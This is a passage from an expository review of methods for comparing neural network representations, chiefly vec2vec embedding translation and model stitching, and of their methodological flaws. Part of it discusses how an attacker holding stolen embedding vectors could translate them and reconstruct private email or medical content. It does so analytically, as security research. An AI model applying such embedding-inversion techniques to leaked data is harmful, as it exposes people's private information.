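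The reconstruction loss penalizes any change in a vector that is mapped into the common space and back to its own space. The cycle-consistency loss does the same for a vector that is mapped to the other model's space and back. For a vector $x$, this loss is $\lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x\rVert^2$. Neither loss rules out the swap of cats and trucks, because swapping them again on the way back restores every vector.

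The geometry-preserving loss asks that two texts be as similar after translation as before. If their vectors have a dot product of 0.9, the translated vectors should too:

$$\bigl(x_i \cdot x_j - F_1(x_i) \cdot F_1(x_j)\bigr)^2.$$

This penalizes the swap, unless the passages about trucks relate to everything else just as the passages about cats do. The formula printed in the paper compares the similarities in one batch of texts with those in a translated batch of different texts, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The comparison above is probably the intended one, because it fits the paper's description of the formula.

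### Vec2vec's results

Jha and colleagues used five main embedding models: GTR, built on the language model T5; GTE, E5 and Stella, built on BERT; and Granite, built on RoBERTa. For each pair, they trained a translator on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the vectors of new passages and ranked 8,192 candidates in the target space by cosine similarity to each translation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose correct counterpart ranked first. Mean rank is the counterpart's average position, so 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance.

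The baselines for vec2vec were the identity map, which leaves the vector unchanged, and optimal transport, which looks for the best overall matching between two sets of vectors. Optimal transport had an easier task because it received the target vectors of the same texts and only had to match them up.

| Direction | vec2vec cosine | vec2vec top-1 | vec2vec mean rank | Identity top-1 | Optimal transport cosine | Optimal transport top-1 |
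|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The last two rows provide almost no evidence about translation, because GTE, E5 and Stella share a backbone and their spaces are so alike that vectors can be matched to their counterparts with the identity map, which leaves them unchanged. From GTE to E5, vec2vec has a mean rank of 5.19, worse than the identity map's 1.00. Six of the twenty directions are between models that share a backbone. In the other fourteen, the identity map scores 0.00 and vec2vec scores between 0.82 and 1.00. This is strong evidence that unmatched vectors can be enough to find a map between models with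 different backbones.

The method did less well with CLIP. Translating from Granite to CLIP gave a top-1 accuracy of 0.35, and the reverse gave 0.72. Between CLIP and either GTE or E5, accuracy was 0.01 or less in both directions. Balestriero and LeCun later reported better results with images and text. They trained a text model to represent different descriptions of the same scene similarly, then looked for a rotation between its space and an image model's space without matched pairs. On a test with 100 image categories, the correct category was among the top five 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for language models in earlier work.

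Jha and colleagues also tested their translators on tweets and hospital patient records, without retraining. The translators mostly did well on tweets, although top-1 accuracy from GTR to E5 fell to 0.53. On the medical records, the fourteen directions between different backbones scored between 0.01 and 0.60. GTR to E5 was one of the two worst, with a mean rank of 1,414 out of 8,192, which is better than chance but of little use for finding a particular record. The medical results hardly support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that vec2vec learns translations that don't depend on the subject matter.

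They also tested what the translated vectors reveal about the texts. For each medical record, they found the ten disease descriptions closest to the translated vector, and the test succeeded if at least one was right. From Granite to GTE it succeeded for 36% of records, against 13% for untranslated vectors. From GTR to E5 it succeeded for 9%, no better than with untranslated vectors, while GTR and E5 scored 88% and 97% on their own vectors. They also reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 company emails and used GPT-4o to judge whether it gave away any information about the original. For some pairs, it did for as many as 80% of the emails. Even a slight leak counts in this test, though one reconstruction did turn an email to a John about trades into "future transactions may await John G".

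### Why cosine similarity proves little

On the medical records, translations from GTR to E5 had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to their targets, almost the same as the 0.83 on Wikipedia passages, but top-1 accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.01. Optimal transport had a higher cosine similarity on the same records, 0.93, but its mean rank was 4,010, close to chance.

The vectors of an embedding model tend to share a large common component. Suppose every vector has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along one shared direction and 0.6 along a direction of its own. A translator that ignores its input and always returns the shared direction has a cosine of 0.8 with every target, but it finds the right passage only about once in 8,192 tries. For the five models here, Dar puts the shared component at roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length. The proportion is probably higher for medical records, which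 resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do.

Optimal transport's scores fit this explanation. Its output for each passage is a weighted average of target vectors, so when the weights are nearly even, the output is close to the average of all the target vectors. Its cosine depends almost entirely on the target model. It scored 0.70 on all four maps into GTR and between 0.83 and 0.84 on all four into E5. It scored 0.84 from GTE to E5, where it matched every passage correctly, and 0.83 from GTR to E5, where it matched almost none.

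Top-1 accuracy and rank don't have this problem, because a constant answer can't single out the right candidate. But they depend on how similar the candidates are. A translator that can distinguish a passage about volcanoes from one about tax law may not be able to distinguish passages about two cases of pneumonia.

### Choosing the best run

Adversarial training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained from several random starts and reported the best. They also ran 15 starts for a pair with a shared backbone and 15 for a pair without one. They label both pairs E5 to GTE, so it is not clear which models the second pair involved. Within ten passes through the data, 14 of the 15 runs with a shared backbone reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 3 of the 15 without one. At the lower rate, it would take 11 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success, and a full run takes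 one to seven days on a graphics processor.

Jha and colleagues don't say how they decided which run was best, which matters for their claim that vec2vec needs no matched data. In the appendix, they judge runs by top-1 accuracy, which can only be computed from matched pairs. If they also used accuracy to choose the runs they reported, some matched data affected the result, though not the training, whereas choosing by the training losses would have required none. An attacker with only stolen vectors would have to use the losses, and Jha and colleagues don't test whether these distinguish good runs from bad ones.

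The instability also weakens the evidence that every part of vec2vec is necessary. Jha and colleagues retrained the GTE-to-GTR translator with one part missing at a time. Removing the cycle-consistency loss, the geometry-preserving loss, or the discriminators in the common space cut top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. Accuracy was also 0.00 with every part in place but untuned training settings. Judging by the total number of models they report training, they seem to have trained each variant once. GTE and GTR have different backbones, and if most runs on such pairs fail even with the complete method, a single failure could be due to an unlucky initialization.

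### A linear map is enough

Dar suspected that neither the adversarial training nor the nonlinear networks were needed. His mini-vec2vec, from October 2025, searches for a linear map that is nearly a rotation. Its approach is similar to matching the gaps between clusters.

Dar first subtracts each space's average vector and scales all vectors to length 1. He divides each space separately into 20 clusters and tabulates the similarity between every two cluster centres in that space. He then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two spaces that makes the tables agree best. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, too many to test, so the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it by swaps. Dar makes 30 such attempts and keeps the pairing with the highest agreement. He repeats the whole procedure, clustering included, 30 times so that a few bad pairings have little effect.

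The paired cluster centres then serve as anchors. A passage's relative representation is its set of similarities to all the anchors, which can be compared across the two spaces. Dar matches each vector from the first space with the average of the 50 vectors from the second whose relative representations are closest, and fits a rotation to these pairs with the Procrustes formula. He then translates the vectors with this rotation, finds new neighbours in the target space and refits, blending each new rotation with the old one. He repeats this 50 to 100 times. Because a blend of two rotations is not exactly a rotation, the final map is only approximately rigid. A last correction uses 500 clusters.

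The process takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and uses about 26,000 vectors from each model instead of a million. On Natural Questions, the only collection Dar tested, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all twenty directions. From GTR to E5 it was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for vec2vec. Vec2vec was clearly better only from Stella to GTR, with 1.00 compared with 0.96. The nonlinear networks in vec2vec therefore seem unnecessary for these models.

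The procedure chooses among its own attempts without matched pairs, but they played a small role in one case. When mapping between GTR and GTE, the method often settled on a poor solution until Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Poor solutions have an accuracy of about 90% instead of nearly 100%, a difference that can only be measured with matched pairs.

Although the passages weren't matched, the two models in both studies embedded random samples of the same collection, so the two clouds had the same mix of subjects. Neither study trained a map on collections with different subjects, such as one model's embeddings of legal emails and another's of Wikipedia articles, which would be closer to a real attacker's position. Jha and colleagues did test a map on medical records, but they had already learned it from well-matched collections. Training also required large enough samples.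 When Jha and colleagues trained on 10,000 vectors from GTE, top-1 accuracy to GTR was 0.01; with 50,000 it was 0.81.

Translated vectors can be accurate enough for retrieval while still being far from the correct vectors. After translation with mini-vec2vec, their average cosine similarity to the correct vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71, an angle of roughly 45 to 60 degrees. Once the shared component is removed, most unrelated vectors in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a vector 60 degrees away can still be by far the nearest.

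Jha and colleagues and Dar both expected a map to exist because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024. It holds that networks' representations converge on one shared structure as the networks grow and learn from more data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for biases that inflate similarity scores in larger networks, and found that more capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in the links that connect the whole set of inputs. They compared language models with image and video models, so the finding may not carry over to pairs of text embedding models. If it does, no rigid map, such as a rotation, can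 match such spaces exactly.

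## Can a stitch succeed when the two networks rely on different information?

Bansal and colleagues expected stitching to fail between two networks of the same design with very different internal representations. Smith and colleagues tested the belief behind this expectation, that networks which can be aligned must hold similar information. They built networks that relied on different information and stitched them together.

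### Colours into a digit classifier

Smith and colleagues used MNIST images with a coloured background added to each handwritten digit. In the version called Correlated, colour and digit always agree. For example, every 0 is on red and every 1 is on green. A network could classify these images by colour or by shape. To control which one a network used, they trained ResNet-18 networks on altered versions of the data. The Digit network was trained to name digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, where colour was no help. The Colour network was trained on the same kind of images but had to name the colour. The Colour-Only network was trained on flat patches of colour with no digit on them.

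They then fitted and tested the stitching layer on the Correlated images, with the Digit network as the receiver. The Digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. When either colour network was the sender and the cut came before the first residual block (a group of layers), the hybrid scored 99.9%. By the usual standard, both colour networks are fully compatible with a receiver that ignores colour.

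The stitch may succeed because the Colour network's early layers pass on shapes even though the network never needed them, so the receiver could still be using the digit. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the data. They stitched Colour-Only, as the sender, to a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST. They trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone, with each colour standing for one class. The hybrid scored 100% at every cut.

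The receiver's own score of 99.0% was on handwritten digits, which are much harder to tell apart than ten flat colours. So the extra point doesn't mean that the colour network improved the receiver. Surprisingly, late layers trained only on the shapes of digits perfectly sorted images that contained no shapes.

A defender of stitching could reply that this is not the original test. Bansal and colleagues trained the stitching layer on the task that both networks had learned, whereas Smith and colleagues trained it on a task that the receiver had never seen. They acknowledge the departure and argue that they needed it to exclude leaked information. The reply is partly persuasive, because neither experiment both keeps the receiver's kind of images and excludes leakage. But a researcher still can't tell from an ordinary stitch's high score whether the receiver is using the information it was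 trained on.

### The stitching layer as a lookup table

Both networks sort their inputs into ten groups. The sender's vectors for red patches lie close together, well away from its vectors for green ones. The receiver's late layers process vectors that fall into one group for each digit. The stitching layer only has to move each of the sender's clusters to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer.

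Imagine a sender with two-dimensional representations that puts red patches near (0, 0), green near (1, 0) and blue near (0, 1). The receiver answers "0" near (5, 5), "1" near (−5, 0) and "2" near (0, −5). The affine map

$$T(x, y) = (5 - 10x - 5y,\; 5 - 5x - 10y)$$

sends red to "0", green to "1" and blue to "2". A red patch slightly off centre, at (0.1, 0), lands at (4, 4.5), which is still close to "0". There are six ways to pair three colours with three digits, and each has an affine map that fits it exactly. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that red has anything in common with 0.

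The same holds for ten classes in a larger space. Let $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ be the centres of the sender's clusters and $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ any ten targets in the receiver's space. The centres are affinely independent if the nine differences $c_k - c_1$ are linearly independent, which is practically certain for ten random points in a space of 64 or 512 dimensions. A matrix can take any values we like on linearly independent vectors, so there is a matrix $M$ with $M(c_k - c_1) = t_k - t_1$ for every $k$. The affine map $T(x) = M(x - c_1) + t_1$ then sends every centre to its target. For an input whose vector misses its centre by $e$,

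$$T(c_k + e) = t_k + Me,$$

so the receiver gives the right answer as long as $Me$ is small enough to stay in the region around $t_k$. This is easy when the clusters are tight and far apart.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the ship tested the map because it was the fourth point, and the map could fit the other three exactly. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the map can fit all ten class centres exactly, so none of them tests it. The individual images around each centre still could, but task loss matching only measures whether they are classified correctly.

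This argument is exact only at the last cut, where the network has pooled the whole image into one vector. There the rest of the receiver is a linear classifier, so the stitching layer and the receiver together form a linear classifier on the sender's vectors. At earlier cuts, the stitching layer applies the same affine map at every position in the grid, so it can't choose a different target for each position. A flat patch of colour gives roughly the same vector at every position, and the map turns this uniform grid into another uniform grid. For the stitch to work, the receiver must classify some uniform grid as a 3 and another as an 8, though no handwritten digit would produce either. The perfect scores at the early cuts suggest that such grids exist.

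### Noise, shifted labels and birdsong

Smith and colleagues suspect that their stitches worked largely because the representations were well clustered, though they don't give this geometrical argument. To test their suspicion, they replaced the sender's representations with random data. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and passed 6,000 noisy copies of each to the stitching layer. The hybrid again matched the Digit receiver's accuracy.

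They repeated this with a thousand random clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which classifies 76.13% of test photographs correctly. It classified fewer than 5% of the noise vectors correctly at the two earliest cuts, 96.59% when they entered before the third residual block, and 100% at every later cut. When Smith and colleagues widened the clusters for an MNIST receiver, accuracy fell from 99.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1.0. The receiver's accuracy on digits was 98%, so random noise can score slightly higher or lower than the network's own early layers, depending on its spread.

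Results from untrained senders fit the same explanation. Bansal and colleagues' untrained control had failed at late cuts, but when Smith and colleagues passed colour patches through an untrained ResNet-18, the hybrid with the greyscale receiver scored 100% at every cut. A simple linear classifier could also identify the colours perfectly from every layer of the untrained network, whereas its accuracy on greyscale digits fell from about 98% in the early layers to 83% at the end. Random layers gradually mix up the digits but keep the colours separate, so an untrained control can fail on one dataset and succeed on another, depending on how easy the inputs are to separate.

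The experiment closest to a lookup uses a single network. Smith and colleagues cut a greyscale MNIST classifier, rejoined it with a stitching layer, and trained that layer on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as "8". Accuracy was high at the later cuts but suffered at the early ones. On one network they tried every shift from one to nine and got similar results. Because both halves come from the same network, the correct map is the one that leaves every vector unchanged. Yet at the later cuts, a map that systematically confuses the digits scores about as well on the shifted labels as the correct map does on the true ones. Task loss matching is like overly charitable interpretation in that it finds whatever reading makes the sender right by the chosen labels.

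The paper also includes a stitch between birdsong and photographs. The receiver was a ResNet-50 that identified ten bird species from pictures of their songs (spectrograms) with 77.98% accuracy. The sender was an ImageNet network, and the stitching layer learned to assign ten kinds of photograph to the ten species. The hybrid classified 15.40% of the photographs correctly when cut before the first block, 75.60% at the second-to-last cut, and 88.40% at the last cut, the only one where it beat the receiver's own score. At the last cut the receiver contributes just a linear classifier, so the result shows only that an ImageNet network separates ten ImageNet classes well, which was already known.

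Some stitches failed when Smith and colleagues connected an ordinary ImageNet network, which relies heavily on texture, to one trained on Stylized ImageNet, where altered textures force a network to use shape. The ordinary network worked as a sender from the third block onwards. In the other direction, the hybrid's accuracy never exceeded 49.17%, compared with 76.13% for the ImageNet receiver alone. Here too, a difference in separability would explain the result, since the Stylized network was much less accurate on its own images and probably separated the classes less cleanly.

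These experiments also undermine the use of stitching to judge which of two representations is better. Bansal and colleagues inferred that the sender had the better representation when the hybrid outperformed the receiver. On the Correlated images, the Digit network scored 97.8% alone and 99.9% with Colour-Only as its sender, which implies that Colour-Only's representation is better, but Colour-Only scored 68.6% alone and 98.5% with Digit as its sender, which implies the opposite. Even stitching the Digit network to itself raised its score to 99.5%. The stitching layer was evidently learning something new from the Correlated images, probably to use colour.

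Requiring a good stitch in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega do in their definition of functional similarity, doesn't help here because both directions succeed. Their definition is relative to a task, and if the task is to predict the label of a Correlated image, colour and shape provide the same information about it. The two networks are therefore functionally similar in this sense, which differs from what Bansal and colleagues meant by equivalent internal representations.

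Smith and colleagues deny that their results reflect a "shared understanding of reality" of the kind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. That seems right for birdsong, photographs and noise. Networks might still converge on a shared structure as they improve, but a successful stitch is poor evidence that they have converged.

### Stitching distant layers

Earlier results had already hinted at a problem. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained the sixteen possible versions of a small ResNet, with ten to eighteen layers, on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every residual block of the sender to every block of the receiver, whereas Bansal and colleagues had joined only matching layers. Since layers at different depths are supposed to do different jobs, Hernandez and colleagues expected each layer to stitch well to its counterpart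 and perhaps to a few neighbours.

Nearly every sender layer stitched well to all the receiver layers at or before its own relative depth. Even the final block of one network could feed the first block of another with little loss of accuracy. Stitching early layers to late ones gave low accuracy. In the random-network controls, accuracy was low almost everywhere except where the stitch skipped only a layer or two of random weights.

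Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the stitch may pass on enough information, either because layers keep more detail about the image than researchers assume or because only the class has to survive, which any late layer can supply. The second, which they call the "hacking" hypothesis, is that the stitching layer finds an unrealistic state that happens to make the receiver give the right answer. To test this, they trained other stitching layers to match the receiver's own states. If the ordinary stitching layers were hacking, their output should have been orders of magnitude further from those states than the output of the matched layers. It was usually further, but not by that much, and they left the hypothesis unconfirmed.

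### States that the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then gave several similarity measures a test that any sensible measure should pass. Within one network, every layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. For task loss matching, this means that a stitching layer that feeds layer 6 from layer 5 should give at least as good a hybrid as one that feeds it from layer 2 or layer 8 of the same network.

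Direct matching and CKA both identified the right layer in every case. Task loss matching did so in only 51 of 80 cases (63.75%) for the ResNets, which have eight blocks each, and 29 of 120 (24.17%) for the transformers, which have twelve. Guessing would give 10 correct matches for each group. Some of the failures may be near-ties, since relative accuracy was excellent for most pairs of layers and tiny differences could determine which pair scored highest. But even then, the measure would still fail to distinguish most of the layers.

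The label training must be responsible, because Balogh and Jelasity started it from the direct-matching solution, which had passed. For a layer stitched to itself, the starting point was the identity map. They hypothesized that training moves the stitching layer's output to regions that the receiver's early layers never reach, but where its late layers happen to give the right answer. Such states are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the late layers encountered in training.

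To test the idea, they trained a separate detector network for each layer to distinguish the states that CIFAR-10 images produce there from the states that unrelated images produce. They then gave the detectors the output of the stitching layers. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random stitched state as stranger than a random genuine one. It is 0.5 if the detector can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. After task loss matching, AUROC was close to 1 for many pairs of layers, although the hybrids were mostly very accurate. Only early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts generally looked genuine. After direct matching, the states looked genuine whenever the hybrid did well.

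This supports the hacking hypothesis better than the earlier comparison did. But an out-of-distribution state can be harmless. In the two-dimensional example, a map put the ship far from its proper place, which a detector would have flagged as strange, but this did no harm because the receiver ignored the number that was wrong. The detectors therefore show that the receiver is working in unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason to distrust the similarity score, but not that it is using the wrong information. Balogh and Jelasity also say they don't know how far the problem extends beyond the image classifiers they tried.

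They still think task loss matching can provide evidence against similarity. The method is so permissive that if it can't make two layers work together, the layers are probably not functionally similar.

### Stricter ways to fit the map

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it has to reproduce the receiver's own states and so can't easily create new ones. They tested how closely it and other measures tracked differences in probing accuracy, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on a layer's representations. In twelve settings, the rank correlation for direct matching was between 0.86 and 0.98. It fell as low as 0.63 for CKA and, in one case, to about zero for a distance based on the best rotation. But probing accuracy measures how well a layer separates the classes, so this comparison couldn't show whether two layers separate them by colour or by shape.

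Direct matching performed less well when the two layers came from different networks. Measured by the hybrid's accuracy, it identified the corresponding layer in another network in 66.39% of cases for ResNets and 11.85% for transformers, compared with 8.33% for guessing. CKA identified it in 96.11% and 34.81% of cases, respectively. The accuracy of hybrids made by direct matching can also collapse, as Csiszárik and colleagues found.

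Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a compromise called functional latent alignment. It compares the hybrid with the receiver at the stitch and also at the later layers, up to the one before the final classifier. Let $h_l(x)$ be the hybrid's state at the receiver's layer $l$ and $g_{\le l}(x)$ the receiver's own state there. If the receiver has $L$ layers and enters the hybrid after layer $j$, the method looks for

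$$\min_T \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\sum_{l=j}^{L-1} C_l\, \frac{\lVert h_l(x_k) - g_{\le l}(x_k)\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x_k)\rVert}.$$

The weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's state prevents layers with large values from dominating the sum. An error in a direction that the later layers ignore counts only at the stitch, whereas an error that they use counts again at every layer. The method doesn't use labels, so it can't raise its score by reaching the right answer in an unusual way.

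Neither method can detect that two networks reach the same state from different information, as Athanasiadis and colleagues showed with a variant of the colour experiment. They marked CIFAR-10 images with pixels whose colour indicated the class, with one colour for all cats, for example. A sender trained on these images relied on the pixels so heavily that it did little better than chance without them. The receiver, trained on ordinary images, did about equally well with and without the pixels. When fitted on the marked images, the stitching layer achieved high similarity in the deep layers under every objective, including direct matching and functional latent alignment.

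The lookup mechanism probably explains this too. On marked images, the receiver's deep states form ten clusters, one for each class, because it recognises the animals and vehicles. The sender's states form the same ten clusters because it recognises the pixels. A stitch can therefore satisfy direct matching fairly well by moving each sender cluster onto its counterpart in the receiver.

### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

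Invariance-aware stitching, also from Athanasiadis and colleagues, makes use of the sender's insensitivity to some differences between images. For each training image $x$, they start with random noise and adjust it in 200 small steps until the sender's state at the cut is almost the same as for $x$. The resulting image $x'$ may still produce a completely different response in the receiver. They fit the stitching layer on the new images, using the receiver's own response to each $x'$ as the target, and then test the hybrid on ordinary images.

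The reason this works is that the stitching layer sees only the sender's state. Since $f_{\le i}(x') \approx f_{\le i}(x)$, it follows that

$$T(f_{\le i}(x)) \approx T(f_{\le i}(x')),$$

so the hybrid treats $x$ in the way it learned to treat $x'$. If the receiver responds to both images alike, the hybrid will respond correctly to $x$. If not, it will fail. Suppose $x$ is a marked photograph of a cat. The matching $x'$ needs the right coloured pixel but no cat. The receiver, which looks for cats, gives some arbitrary answer to $x'$, and the stitching layer learns to turn the pixel into that answer.

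The method must train the stitching layer on targets from the receiver. If the layer learns from the correct labels instead, $x'$ keeps the label "cat" and there is no conflict. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained hybrids on labels as a check. These hybrids did about as well on the new images as on ordinary ones, so the new images had kept the information the sender needed.

They scored the hybrids by agreement probability, which compares the probabilities that the hybrid and the receiver give to each class and equals 1 when those probabilities are identical. They stitched four senders to the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a self-supervised network, and the network that relied on pixels. In ordinary stitching, all four reached high agreement in the deep layers. In invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell faster the more the sender's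 training differed from the receiver's, and for the pixel network it quickly dropped to chance.

Another experiment tested whether the stitching layer picks up cues that neither network has learned. The sender had trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on unmarked CIFAR-10 images, but the stitching layer trained on images with the class-marking pixels. Under every objective, the ordinary hybrids agreed less with the receiver when the researchers shuffled these pixels between classes, which shows that the hybrids had come to depend on them. Invariance-aware stitching removed most of this dependence, though some remained in transformers when the target was the receiver's output.

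The new method also revises a finding about robust networks, which adversarial training has taught to resist small, deliberate changes to an image that would otherwise fool them. In 2023 Balogh and Jelasity used task loss matching to show that robust and non-robust networks are functionally similar, which was surprising because they respond so differently to such changes. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found them similar on unaltered images when they used ordinary stitching. With invariance-aware stitching, they found clear differences, and pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination, including two non-robust networks. This fits earlier evidence that non-robust networks each learn to ignore different things and that adversarial training reduces these differences. Robust and non-robust networks therefore probably looked similar in the earlier tests because the stitch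 was too permissive.

The method has its own weaknesses. Athanasiadis and colleagues admit that there is no independent standard of functional similarity, so they judge methods by whether the results match intuition, for example that a pixel network and an ordinary one should score low. The defence of stitching against CKA was circular in a similar way, although here the researchers at least knew what each network relied on. No fitting objective was best for all the designs they tried, and matching the receiver's output failed to recover the identity map even when they stitched a large transformer to itself. The synthetic images were less faithful on higher-resolution photographs than on CIFAR-10, and all the experiments used image classifiers.

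The test is also one-sided, because it covers only what the sender ignores. A sender that registers both colour and shape would pass with a receiver that uses only shape, since any two images the sender can't tell apart have the same shape. The researcher has to run the test in the other direction to find out that the receiver ignores colour.

### Swapping part of a state

All of these methods replace the receiver's entire state at the cut. Model Alignment Search (Grant, 2025) replaces only part of it, then checks whether the replacement changes the receiver's behaviour in the predicted way. This is a causal intervention, because the researcher changes one thing inside a running network and observes the effect.

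Grant's main examples are small networks that count. Each reads a series of between 1 and 20 object tokens, followed by a trigger, and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose network A has read three objects and network B has read five. For each network, the method learns a rotation, up to an overall scale, that gathers the activity affecting behaviour into a few coordinates and leaves the rest in the others. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be these maps, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that picks out the relevant coordinates. If the networks have the same number of neurons, the new state for A is

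$$h_A' = Q_A^{-1}\bigl((I - D)\,Q_A h_A + D\,Q_B h_B\bigr).$$

A keeps its own irrelevant activity but receives its relevant activity from B. If the two networks encode number in compatible ways, A should now give five responses, although it read three objects. The score is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted result, in the direction where that proportion is lowest. The directions include A to B, B to A, and one run of a network to another run of the same network.

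The swaps within one network address the problem of leaked information. Colour might pass through the early layers of a digit classifier without affecting its answers, and an ordinary stitching layer can still use it. But transferring that colour activity from one run of the digit classifier to another doesn't change the answer, so training favours a rotation that leaves colour out of the relevant part.

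Ordinary stitching can also succeed while ignoring all the natural variation in the receiver's states. Because it replaces the whole state, it needs only one adequate state for each answer. Grant found that an ordinary stitch between two counting networks was almost perfect with a rank-2 matrix, which can pass on only two independent numbers, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions.

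Few swaps of internal states succeeded between a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token, and a transformer trained on the same counting task, even though CKA showed fairly high similarity between their states. Earlier work suggests this is because the transformer recomputes the count from the tokens at each step, so changing the count in one state has little effect on the rest of its run. Grant also compared recurrent networks trained to count with others trained to round the count to a multiple of three, or to give its remainder after division by four. One number variable could be swapped successfully within each network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less successful. In a trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, swaps were more successful between versions fine-tuned to be toxic than between toxic and non-toxic versions.

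Grant acknowledges that most of these tasks are simple and that the method can't guarantee it has removed all irrelevant activity. The method also depends on the researcher's choice of variable. If the chosen variable is everything that affects behaviour and the swap includes every dimension, the method becomes equivalent to stitching.

Swapping states between the networks would probably not reveal that the colour network relies on colour either. Near the output, a colour classifier and a digit classifier both have a state that represents the class and determines the answer. On the Correlated images, a researcher could swap the class from one network into the other and get the predicted result. This would show that each network uses its state, but not whether it computed that state from colour or from shape. To find that out, a researcher has to vary the inputs, as Athanasiadis and colleagues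 do with images that the sender cannot tell apart.

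## How much freedom may the map have before its success tells us nothing?

An affine stitching layer can act as a lookup table that pairs ten clusters of states with ten answers. A more flexible map can do the same with much messier clusters, and an unrestricted map can connect almost any two networks. A very strict map can fail even when the networks encode the same information. The significance of a success therefore depends on which maps the researcher allowed.

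### From reordering to any function at all

The table lists families of maps from strictest to loosest, for two layers of 512 neurons each. The last column assumes that the map reproduces the receiver's state for new inputs, which task loss matching does not require.

| Family | Adjustable values | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of neurons | None, only a choice of ordering | The neurons of the two networks do the same jobs, one for one |
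| Rotation or reflection | 130,816 | The inputs have the same distances and angles in both spaces |
| Affine map | 262,656 | Any weighted sum of the receiver's neurons is also, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the sender's |
| Small nonlinear network | As many as the researcher chooses | A few steps of computation lead from the sender's state to the receiver's |
| Any function | No limit | The sender never gives one state to two inputs that the receiver distinguishes |

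Csiszárik and colleagues tried several of these on image classifiers. Reordering is too strict, but they approached it with a penalty that pushes the entries of the stitching matrix towards zero. In a reordering of 64 channels, 63 of every 64 entries are zero. The accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply once 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, but task loss matching still found a usable map. In a 64-channel layer, that many zeros leaves about 6 to 13 sender channels feeding each receiver channel. In the later layers, the best rotation gave hybrids as accurate as the best linear map, so being able to stretch some axes and shrink others made little difference there.

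The step from affine maps to small networks matters more. Suppose the sender's state is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, and the receiver's state is a single number that is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are equal and −1 if they aren't. No affine map can produce the receiver's state from the sender's, because an affine map sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their outputs. The point (0, 0) is midway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it would have to go to 1, but it is also midway between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it would have to go to −1. A network with two hidden neurons can do it by computing $|a + b| - 1$, which is correct in all four cases. The sender's state contains the information needed to tell whether $a$ equals $b$, but the map makes the comparison.

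### Counting points

Each number in the output of an affine map from a 512-dimensional layer depends on 513 adjustable values: 512 weights and a shift. Each example gives one equation for those values, so an affine map can send any 513 affinely independent points to any outputs. It would fit just as well if we shuffled the receiver's vectors so that each photograph was paired with the vector for a different one. A perfect fit on 513 such examples is therefore no evidence that the networks agree.

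A good fit becomes informative when there are many more examples than adjustable values. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a layer that has one vector per image, direct matching has to satisfy nearly a hundred times as many equations as there are unknowns. The same images constrain task loss matching much less, because if the sender's states form ten tight clusters, the images behave almost like ten points.

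Held-out inputs show whether the map has just memorised its examples. But a new cat photograph that lands in the existing cat cluster tests little beyond how tight that cluster is. A harder test would fit the map by direct matching on eight of ten classes and check where it sends the other two.

An untrained control network tests for a different problem, that the map would have succeeded whatever the sender had learned. The control has to use the same inputs as the real test, because an untrained network can succeed when the inputs are as easy as the colour patches.

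### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens when a map between a network and an algorithm has no limits. An algorithm here is a procedure with definite intermediate values. In one of their tasks, the input has four parts, and the answer is "true" if the first two parts and the last two parts are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. One algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results.

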